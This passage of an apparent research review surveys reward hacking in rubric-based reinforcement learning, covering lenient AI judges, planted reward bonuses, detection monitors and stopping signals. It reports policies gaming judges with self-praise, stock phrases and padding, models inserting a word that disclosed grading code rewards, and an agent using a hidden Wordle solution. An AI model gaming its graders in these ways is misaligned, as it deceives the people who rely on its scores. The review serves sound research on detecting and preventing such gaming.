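In the fever example, suppose the judge first accepts only "names possible causes", which has a weight of 8. At the next check it also accepts the other three criteria, so 28 points are new.

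| New credit | Weight | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs | 10 | 1 of 3 |
| Addresses when to see a doctor | 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor at once | 10 | 0 of 3 |

The training reward rises from 0.22 to 1, and the exploitation rate is 10/28, or 36 per cent. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 20/28, or 71 per cent. The measure is conservative because it requires all three rejections, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

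With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The researchers also trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions with the weak judge. The rate started near 39 per cent for both and rose by about 25 percentage points, so using a more capable policy didn't prevent the problem.

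A rising rate of false credits doesn't prove that the policy is collecting more of them than before. As genuine improvement slows, correct new credits become scarcer, so the same number of false ones makes up a larger share. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 but was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The policy therefore learned to satisfy more of the rubric at first, and later gained reward from the training judge without any further improvement that the panel could find.

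Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the policies' answers to 1,000 of these conversations. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss is 19 per cent when calculated from the scores they list. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

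### How the judges go wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and described the error in one sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these descriptions into three kinds of error. The table gives their shares, with examples invented for the fever question.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
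| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Mentions both rash and unusual sleepiness | Only rash |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that fever at this age is an emergency | "A doctor can check for infection" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Advises seeing a doctor at once | "See a doctor if the fever lasts more than two days" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that checking rubrics has some fundamental limitations that don't depend on the model. Another explanation is that a single model wrote all the descriptions and was told to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of the failure, which would make errors from different judges look more alike.

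*MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme case called "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score for an empty assurance or generic safety advice although the required content is entirely absent. In some tests, the judge still gave the credit after the experimenters deleted the text that had justified it. One such credit can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.2 of the first score is vacuous credit. The first answer is above the group's average of 0.5, so GRPO makes it more likely. Without the vacuous credit, it would score 0.4 against an average of 0.45, and GRPO would make it less likely.

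### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't, as in training.

At each check, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable those same answers are with the rubric in the prompt and without it. For an answer $o$, let $\ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)$ and $\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o)$ be the average log-probability per token in the two cases. The gap is the average of

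$$\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o).$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is $\log(0.40/0.50) = -0.22$. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means the policy writes almost the same answers whether or not it can see the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training and then levelled off or widened. In every run, its best point was within 100 steps of the panel's, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end and so gave no sign that training should stop earlier. For the three policy sizes trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's reward. Stopping at the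 training judge's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent, which is still a small loss.

The signal works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. The panel scored the starting model's medical answers 0.75 when the model could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't, and the score with the rubric never fell below its starting value during training. But the panel was still scoring against the rubric, so if following the rubric more closely makes answers worse, the gap will keep closing as they get worse. In both runs with the strong judge, the gap was still closing near the end.

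### When the rubric omits part of quality

The strong medical judge mostly agreed with the panel about which criteria the answers met, so this run gives the clearest test of the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to choose the better of two answers, one from the trained policy and one from the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of the prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

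The judges without a rubric saw each pair of answers in both orders and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, then gave an overall rating. The table shows the average ratings for the RubricHub prompts, which are similar to the questions the policy trained on, and for HealthBench.

| Dimension | RubricHub: before | after | HealthBench: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
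| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

All three judges rated the policy's responses to RubricHub prompts as more complete after training but worse in almost every other respect. On HealthBench, the overall decline was about a quarter as large. Among the HealthBench prompts where judging with a rubric and judging without one both produced a winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model 57 per cent of the time.

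With the strong judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose by almost half, which Mahmoud and colleagues take as confirmation that the panel was tracking quality. But judges without a rubric rated the policy's answers to HealthBench questions slightly worse overall than the starting model's. Either the physicians' rubrics are also incomplete, or these judges undervalue something physicians wanted in an answer, and the experiment can't show which.

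Policies trained with the weak judge fell by 2.26 points in overall rating in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for those trained with the strong judge. (These figures differ slightly from the table because they come from a different evaluation.) A better judge therefore prevented much of the decline. But even in the science run with the strong judge, where the rating fell least, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy on only 37.6 per cent of prompts.

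### What the rubrics pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics covered what to include much more than what to avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. "Presence-based" criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. "Absence-based" criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other faults, carried 8.6 per cent, and the rest fitted neither group. The table shows how often the panel accepted each type before and after training.

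| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Contains no false claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids some other fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

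The first five types are presence-based. Scores for safety disclaimers rose most, and a policy can add nearly the same disclaimer to every medical answer. Disclaimers carry only 8.4 per cent of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the total gain in the rubric score. Scores for specific statements, which require the policy to know a particular fact, rose far less. This fits the effort-budget model, in which training favours whatever raises the score most for the least effort.

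The gain in specific statements is still real, since a typical criterion requires a true and relevant fact, such as how blood changes during pregnancy. But answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of false claims rose along with the total number of claims.

To connect the rubric with these changes, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from eight points in training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost exactly zero correlation with the number of these criteria met, so each claim was about as reliable in answers that met more of them as in answers that met fewer.

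These correlations are weak evidence of causation. Length, claims and rubric scores all increased during training, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Mahmoud and colleagues say they haven't established a causal mechanism, and suggest changing the weights as a test.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, ran such a test with the same starting model and prompts from the same collection, but a different training judge. With the ordinary rubric reward, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the starting model's on only 3.1 per cent of test prompts. When the researchers had a language model increase the weights of absence-based criteria and trained again, the preference rate rose to 8.5 per cent. On HealthBench, the rate fell slightly, from 7.1 to 6.3 per cent.

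The low weight of absence-based criteria is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Giving more weight to "does not invent eligibility criteria" can discourage that fault but not faults the rubric doesn't mention, such as padding an answer with true statements. The experiment doesn't rule out the broader explanation that the rubrics omit too many faults.

### Do the judges just prefer short answers?

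Scores fell most for conciseness, so a preference for brevity might also explain the overall ratings. The judges' instructions somewhat encourage this preference, because conciseness is one of the five dimensions and an answer that lists many items with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one.

The scale for factual correctness also counts errors without regard to length, so a longer answer can score lower even when its claims are just as reliable. One or two wrong claims earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. If 5 per cent of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 claims has three and gets a 3. The lower rating has some justification, because a patient who reads all 60 claims encounters more false ones, but it doesn't show that the policy knows less medicine.

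The results of Ryu and colleagues are evidence against a simple preference for brevity. They trained another policy with a reward that also checks whether each sentence is correct and necessary. The policy's medical answers were 45 per cent longer than the starting model's, yet GPT-5.4, given the same instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, preferred them on 68 per cent of prompts.

Their ordinary rubric training also raised the average answer length from 2,432 characters to 9,195, which most readers would find too long. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the policy answered, wished the reader well and signed off as "Qwen", then began a new answer covering the same material, and repeated this until the text broke off. The share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6 to 25.5 per cent. Since the answers were nearly four times as long, they probably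 contained about twice as much useful text and about five times as much that was incorrect or unnecessary.

The judges seem to object more to padding and errors than to length itself. How heavily these faults should weigh against the extra useful information depends on the reader. Ryu and colleagues tried different instructions for the judge, but only on policies trained with other rewards, so judges with less strict instructions might still rate ordinary rubric training more favourably.

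### AI judges as the reference

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies failures, and equals 100 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
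| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agrees with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks, but no better than the strong training judge does. The panel rejects 15 to 21 per cent of that judge's new medical credits, and some of those rejections may therefore be mistaken. The growing disagreement between the panel and the weak judge is better evidence than the level of disagreement at any one time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which similarly compares a training judge with a single stronger judge, points out that a fixed bias in either judge can't make their scores diverge during training.

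But a bias may not stay fixed as the answers change. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, while the trained policies wrote answers up to four times as long as the starting model's. A policy can also learn to mislead the reference judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges, which work through a problem before grading, did this and reached an 89.6 per cent win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. The gap between the two judges would not have exposed this kind of hacking, because the text misled both.

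The comparison with experts also covers only verdicts on individual criteria. No expert compared whole answers from the trained policy and the starting model, so the evidence that the rubrics are incomplete depends more on AI judgment than the evidence about judge error does.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting. Their confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs, so another run might peak a hundred steps earlier or later. The direction of the results is more secure, because the panel's rejections rose in both domains and at three policy sizes, and Ryu and colleagues, who used a different training judge, also found the preference for the starting model. Planting a known bias in the training judge would remove some of the doubt about the reference, because experimenters could then look for that bias directly in the policy's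 answers.

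## Experiments in which the rewarded feature is planted or disclosed

A judge's natural errors are hard to study because nobody has a full list of them or knows how much undeserved reward each one gives. An experimenter who adds a flaw on purpose knows what it rewards, how much, and which answers benefited. Some experiments leave the policy to find the rewarded feature by trial and error. Others describe it to the policy in documents, a rubric or written feedback.

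### A bonus of known size

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL. (They are a different team from the one that wrote the survey of reward hacking.) The reward is

$$R = J + \alpha b,$$

where $J$ is the score, from 0 to 1, that an ordinary judge gives the answer against its rubric. Wang and colleagues call this the clean reward. A second judge looks only for one chosen feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. A medical answer with a clean reward of 0.9 and no bonus therefore scores 0.9, while an answer with a clean reward of 0.5 and the chosen feature scores 1.0.

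The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did both kinds of judging. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO on the HealthBench medical conversations and on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with detailed instructions to follow. They tried four features on each dataset, one at a time:

- lexical: favoured words, which were forms of "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench
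- format: a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections
- tone: good wishes or a reassuring closing line
- self-praise: a statement that the answer meets the user's needs

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, where the total reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The table shows when this began and how each policy scored afterwards on a benchmark for the skill it was being trained in (IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine).

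| Dataset | Bonus for | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | before training | | | 31.7 |
| | nothing | | | 33.3 |
| | lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| | format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | before training | | | 42.8 |
| | nothing | | | 47.4 |
| | tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| | lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
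| | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

All six policies did worse than the one trained on the same data without a bonus, but two of the medical policies still ended slightly above the starting model. The policy trained with the "feel free" bonus gained 1.6 of a possible 4.6 points. A flaw in the reward can therefore reduce an improvement without reversing it. Rewarding self-praise did the most damage on both datasets.

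Results on general benchmarks were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, where an AI evaluator compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct policy trained to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator shares some of the planted judge's preferences.

The researchers set the onset step at the first step where the average gap between total and clean reward reached a threshold and the feature was common enough among answers scoring at least 0.99. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20 per cent of answers have the feature. The feature is also disproportionately common among high-scoring answers, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean reward of only 0.49 to score 0.99. Onset therefore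 marks when the feature became common, which may not be when quality began to suffer. For the format feature, the onset step ranged from 301 to 443 depending on the thresholds.

The clean reward is also only a judge's estimate, and it differed by 0.095 on average from the grades two of the researchers gave to answers from 24 checkpoints. The policy could exploit this judge's errors as well as the planted one, so the comparison with bonus-free training matters more than the clean reward alone.

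When researchers know at which step hacking begins, they can test whether an observer can spot it without seeing the two parts of the reward. An AI agent that read only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from different stages of training located the six onsets with an average error of at most 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which judged a fixed sample of answers one checkpoint at a time, missed three of the six. The test included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

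### What makes a feature easy to discover

Wang and colleagues call a feature discoverable if the policy starts to use it early in training. They tried to explain the differences with an odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An answer counts as successful if its clean reward is above 0.5. If a share $s$ of the successful answers and a share $u$ of the others have the feature, the ratio is

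$$\text{OR} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{u/(1-u)}.$$

If 20 per cent of successful answers and 30 per cent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

Within each dataset, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. The proposed explanation is that ordinary training already favours successful answers, so features that often accompany success also become more common. But each dataset has only three points, which would fall in the predicted order one time in six if the ratio had no bearing on onset. The same kinds of features also appear in both datasets, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

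Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus for one feature in each dataset. They write that the relation held at every size, but their detailed results don't support this. With a bonus of 0.3, the "feel free" closing had a lower ratio than the VerInstruct format (0.79 against 0.88) but a much earlier onset (step 133 against 316). The order was also wrong at a bonus of 1.0. Because these comparisons mix two datasets, they neither confirm nor refute the relation within a dataset.

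The association measured by the odds ratio also seems too weak to account for the delays. If half of the VerInstruct answers without self-praise succeed, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 35 per cent of those with self-praise do. With success worth 1 and failure 0, self-praise goes with a loss of 0.15 in clean reward but earns 0.5, for a net gain of 0.35. The same calculation for the lexical feature gives 0.52. The net gain for self-praise is about a third smaller, but its onset came four times as late. The rest of the delay is probably because the policy seldom praised itself at the start, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is.

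Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied frequency directly by reversing the design. They used judges with natural flaws and planted the habits in the policy. The judges had to check answers to mathematics problems, and some of them accepted a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched any of 14 such patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples containing each pattern at a chosen rate before reinforcement learning.

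Their prediction is based on exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples of a pattern per training step. If the policy writes $N$ answers per step, produces the pattern in a share $p$ of them, and the judge wrongly accepts it with probability $f$, the exposure is $Npf$. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of answers and is accepted 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while one that appears in 0.5 per cent and is accepted 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

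The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often came first in only two. In six more runs with two patterns each, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training and got the first pattern right every time. Exposure did not predict what happened later, and in several runs another pattern that the judge accepted more often took over from the first.

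Because the experimenters set the starting frequencies, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across CHERRL's features. However, it comes from one small policy, and the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. In CHERRL, the second judge is supposed to reward the feature whenever it is present, so exposure would depend mostly on how often the policy produces it. That fits Wang and colleagues' explanation for their two settings without hacking, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Good wishes are unusual in replies to technical instructions, and rigid structures are unusual in medical advice, so the policy may have needed longer to find the bonus, though they did not extend the training to check.

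Chance also affects when hacking begins. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, carried out 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. They ran eight of the training set-ups ten times each, and counted hacking as dominant once half of the sampled answers showed it. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 24 per cent. A policy that hacked more often at the start did not always reach the halfway mark sooner, because the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt also mattered. CHERRL reports one run per setting, so the order of tone and lexical on HealthBench, whose onsets are 23 steps apart, might well change in a repeat. The gap of several hundred steps before self-praise is much less likely to be due to chance.

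### How fast a feature spreads once found

CHERRL treats exploitability as a separate property, measured by how quickly hacking grows after its onset. In five of the six settings, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature. It succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts for the lexical feature, 98.7 per cent for tone and 95 per cent for self-praise, but only 66 per cent for format. They conclude that a feature spreads slowly when it is hard for the policy to produce, which agrees with the effort-budget model. But this conclusion depends on a single slow case, and VerInstruct prompts often contain requirements that may conflict with a fixed three-part structure.

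Larger bonuses brought the onset forward but had less effect on how fast the feature then spread. For the "feel free" closing, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The closing then took 29, 18 and 20 steps respectively to grow from 20 to 60 per cent of answers. The format took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 per cent at every bonus size.

This is partly because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have the same clean reward and only one earns the bonus, that answer's advantage is 1.73 whether the bonus is 0.3 or 0.5. Even a small flaw in the reward can therefore have a strong effect on prompts where the answers are otherwise equally good. The size of the bonus matters when the clean rewards differ. If they are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the third answer gets the bonus, its advantage is 0.55 with a bonus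 of 0.3 and 1.03 with a bonus of 0.5.

### Telling the policy what earns reward

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports an experiment showing that a policy can't learn from a reward it never receives, however large the reward is. The reward for a film review was a score from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, plus 10 points if the review was in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German, but it named an invented chatbot called Pangolin.

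Before reinforcement learning, the experimenters fine-tuned one version of a 7-billion-parameter model on documents about several invented chatbots. These included statements that one chatbot, Pangolin, replies in German, but no examples of it doing so. A control version trained on the same material without the descriptions of Pangolin. Both versions then trained on the reward. After 500 steps, averaged over 50 runs, the version trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88 per cent of the time and received an average reward of 9.16. The control never received the bonus for German, and its average reward was 0.95, close to the maximum available from sentiment alone.

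The documents described a behaviour but not the reward for it. They made the model more likely to try German when it saw the name Pangolin, and reinforcement learning then worked as usual. By the end, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the habit no longer depended on the information that had started it. At 88 per cent German, the German bonus alone comes to 8.8 points, which leaves about 0.4 for sentiment, so the trained model had largely stopped earning the reward for its intended task.

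Models also learn less reliably from descriptions in documents than this result suggests. In a related test, training GPT-3 on hundreds of copies of the same one-sentence descriptions had almost no effect on its behaviour. Accuracy rose to 17 per cent only when the training data phrased each description in many different ways.

Models can exploit a rewarded feature without any training if the prompt discloses it. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, gave five models writing tasks with a style rubric, then added what looked like a piece of the grading code, which gave the maximum score to any text containing a particular irrelevant word. On average, 59 per cent of first answers included the word, from 36 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 71 per cent for o3-mini. A direct instruction not to game the rubric reduced the average to about 42 per cent. When the models criticised their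 first answers, rewrote the rubric and answered again, 3 per cent of the new answers included the word.

The models may include the word partly because they were trained to follow their prompts and treat it as one more requirement. Including it also barely lowers the quality of a response. The experiment shows that models readily act on a disclosed scoring rule, but not that they would do so if it made their responses much worse.

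Disclosing the rubric made little difference to the fall in quality in the medical training described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. This is compatible with the result for the German bonus. A medical model names symptoms and conditions in nearly every answer, so it can learn by trial and error that they earn points. A model almost never answers an English prompt in German, so in that experiment it found the bonus only if it was told about it.

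### Hacking through written feedback

Feedback on a draft also gradually discloses what the evaluator rewards. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model play two roles, an essay judge and an author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and wrote suggestions, and the author revised the essay. Both roles used the same rubric for grammar, depth, detail and style. Each draft then went to three people with a background in the humanities, who scored it against that rubric without seeing the feedback.

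With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only for grammar. For the other criteria, the human scores levelled off after one revision or eventually dropped. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores were rising again by the end. No model's weights changed, so any optimisation happened through the text of the conversation.

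Pan and colleagues think the author and judge shared the same misreadings of the rubric and reinforced them, but two findings complicate that explanation. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. If the essays had simply acquired features that GPT-3.5 overrates, this copy should have overrated them too. The gap between the judge and the humans was also statistically clear only when the judge and author could see the same number of earlier rounds. The judge may have been rewarding the author for following its advice. If so, the inflated score came more from the conversation than from the essay, and an explanation that cited only the essay's features would miss the cause.

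A more recent case fits the pattern of an exploited feature better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which an optimiser repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve a judge's scores. One judge checked whether the written rationales were sound. The optimiser found that certain keywords raised its scores and changed the prompt so that every rationale began with a fixed passage full of them. The scores went up, although the passage added nothing. Nobody had given the optimiser a list of keywords, but it could read and reason about the results of earlier attempts. Finding an exploit this way may take far fewer attempts than adjusting a policy's weights.

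Models can also find a planted flaw by trial and error within a conversation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports tests in which models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with a memory that carried over between games and the solution hidden somewhere they could reach. Many played several games before they first used the hidden solution, and after that they almost always used it again. After a single success, the memory made the behaviour persist, as weight updates do in training.

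### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

CHERRL's bonus is much larger than the effects measured in real rubrics. It adds 0.5 to a clean reward of at most 1. In the medical rubrics tested in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a concrete item without analysing it added only about 0.07. Even CHERRL's smallest bonus was four times as large. Natural flaws as small as the one in the medical rubrics may take longer to exploit, or exploitation of several may increase together without any one standing out.

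A planted bonus is also more consistent than a natural bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models for natural biases, using pairs of answers that differed in a feature such as length or flattery. The models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4 per cent of comparisons. The biased features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. A policy trained against such a model would gain from the feature on only some prompts, whereas the bonus in CHERRL is the same on every prompt.

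Experimenters who choose the flaw in advance don't have to find it. CHERRL's designers could describe each of its features to a judge, and each run had only one. A natural judge has an unknown number of flaws, and several may be present in the same answer. An experiment with a planted flaw can measure how a policy responds to that flaw, but it can't show which flaws a natural judge has or how much of the reward they account for.

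The planted features also have almost no value of their own. A closing "feel free" doesn't improve medical advice, and a film review in German is of little use to someone who asked in English. But the features named in real explanations, such as warning signs or citations, are often useful in moderation. Experiments with planted features can't show when adding more of a useful feature starts to make an answer worse.

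## Experiments in which training on explained features improved quality

Several groups have rewarded models for features that most readers would want more of, such as true dates and correct doses, rather than stock phrases like "feel free". This produced better answers than using a single overall score as the reward. The evidence is uneven, because in some of these experiments the same judge supplied the reward and did the final grading.

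### Thirteen named features and a regression

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward from 13 properties that a person can name, such as factuality, readability, repetitiveness and excessive length. A language model scored each response on each property, and the reward was a weighted sum of these scores, with weights fitted to human preferences by logistic regression. With response length added, the regression had 14 weights. The ordinary reward model used for comparison was a fine-tuned network with 3 billion parameters, so it had far more capacity to fit accidental patterns in the data.

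Go and colleagues trained two copies of each kind of model on separate halves of the preference data. They used one copy to select the best of up to 256 responses and scored that response with the other. As the number of responses grew, the two ordinary reward models' scores diverged, which suggests that the first copy's selections reflected its own quirks. The compositional models' scores stayed much closer together. In a version of Gao and colleagues' gold-model test, the compositional models also had a smaller gap between proxy and gold scores, and the two scores began to diverge later.

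Claude 2, which had no part in scoring the features, then compared the response each reward model ranked best of 16 with a random one. On one dialogue dataset, it preferred the compositional model's choice 74 per cent of the time and the choice of an ordinary reward model built on the same network 59 per cent of the time. On a second dataset, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent, a difference well within sampling error.

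No policy was trained on this reward. Choosing the best of 256 samples changes the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most $\log 256 - 255/256$, or about 4.5, and can exploit only flaws that the untrained model already produces. The result shows that named features with few weights resist mild optimisation better, at least on these datasets.

### A rubric for every prompt

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own rubric, which GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote from a reference answer. These rubrics can include details that a fixed list of properties can't, such as the right dose for a particular patient. For a question about severe acidosis, one criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, so an answer that only mentions bicarbonate shouldn't meet it.

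"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with GRPO, on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric method, the judge read a rubric before giving the same kind of rating. This method improved on the baseline by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The usual method, a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts on each criterion, did somewhat worse. Rubrics are attractive as explanations because a weighted sum shows exactly how much each criterion contributed, but nobody can calculate this for the overall ratings that worked best.

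Both gains are relative, so a model that answered 35 per cent of the science questions correctly would need to reach only about 37.5 per cent for a gain of 7 per cent. The science result is still the more independent measurement, because the questions have an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini applied the physicians' rubrics, so any leniency that the policy had learned to exploit in training could also have raised its final score.

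A further experiment trained policies on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations from it.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

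Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for 7.8 points of the 12-point difference between the first and fourth rows, so much of the advantage could come from better information. But a rubric written without the reference answer did just as well, which suggests that the breakdown into criteria also helps.

It is less clear what the rubric helps with. In a similar test, rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a much weaker model, still led to a score of 31.9. Specific questions may make the judge more accurate no matter who writes them, or training on almost any rubric may make a policy more thorough, which HealthBench rewards. HealthBench scores can't distinguish between these explanations. They also rose during the longer rubric training in which judges without a rubric came to prefer the starting model, and the main evaluations of Gunjal and colleagues include no such comparison of whole answers.

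### Checklists and fixed pairs of answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already good at following instructions. For each of 130,000 real user requests, a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family read several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It then scored pairs of new answers on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores each time. Where a program could check an item, such as whether the text contains a given word, the program's result also counted.

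The policy produced two answers to each request before training, and the researchers kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. A policy trained this way can still learn a bad habit that the pairs favour, but it can't find new answers that exploit the judge's mistakes by trial and error.

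The table compares the model before training with three versions trained the same way on preferences from different sources. Each IFEval figure is the average of the benchmark's four accuracy scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Same judge without checklists | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
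| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
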